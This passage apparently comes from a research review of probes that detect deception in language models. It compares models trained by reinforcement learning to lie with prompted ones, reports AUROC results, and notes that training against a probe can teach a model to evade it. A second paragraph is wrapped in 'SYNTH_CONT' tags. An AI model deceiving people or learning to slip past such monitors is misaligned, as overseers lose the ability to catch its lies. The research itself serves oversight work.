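That comparison includes every change between the base and chat versions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Neither do Cooney and colleagues' models, which learned to lie by imitating written transcripts. Jayabahu cites a closer test by Taufeeque and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning that never involved the probe. Average AUROC outside the probe's training domain fell to 0.376 across four models, with a standard deviation of 0.261. This below-chance average could reflect either reversed rankings or lost information. Training a model against a probe can also teach it to evade that probe, so results from models without such training may overstate a monitor's reliability.

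In Jayabahu's own experiments, the ally probe scored 0.000 on a Llama-3.1-8B trained with reinforcement learning and at least 0.985 on one prompted to deceive, but the prompted model also deceived less reliably. In pairs from other model families that were equally truthful to allies and equally deceptive to rivals, the probe at the answer position scored 0.000 on both models. The gap between the Llama models may therefore have reflected how consistently they deceived, or some other difference between them, rather than whether they learned to deceive through reinforcement learning or a prompt.
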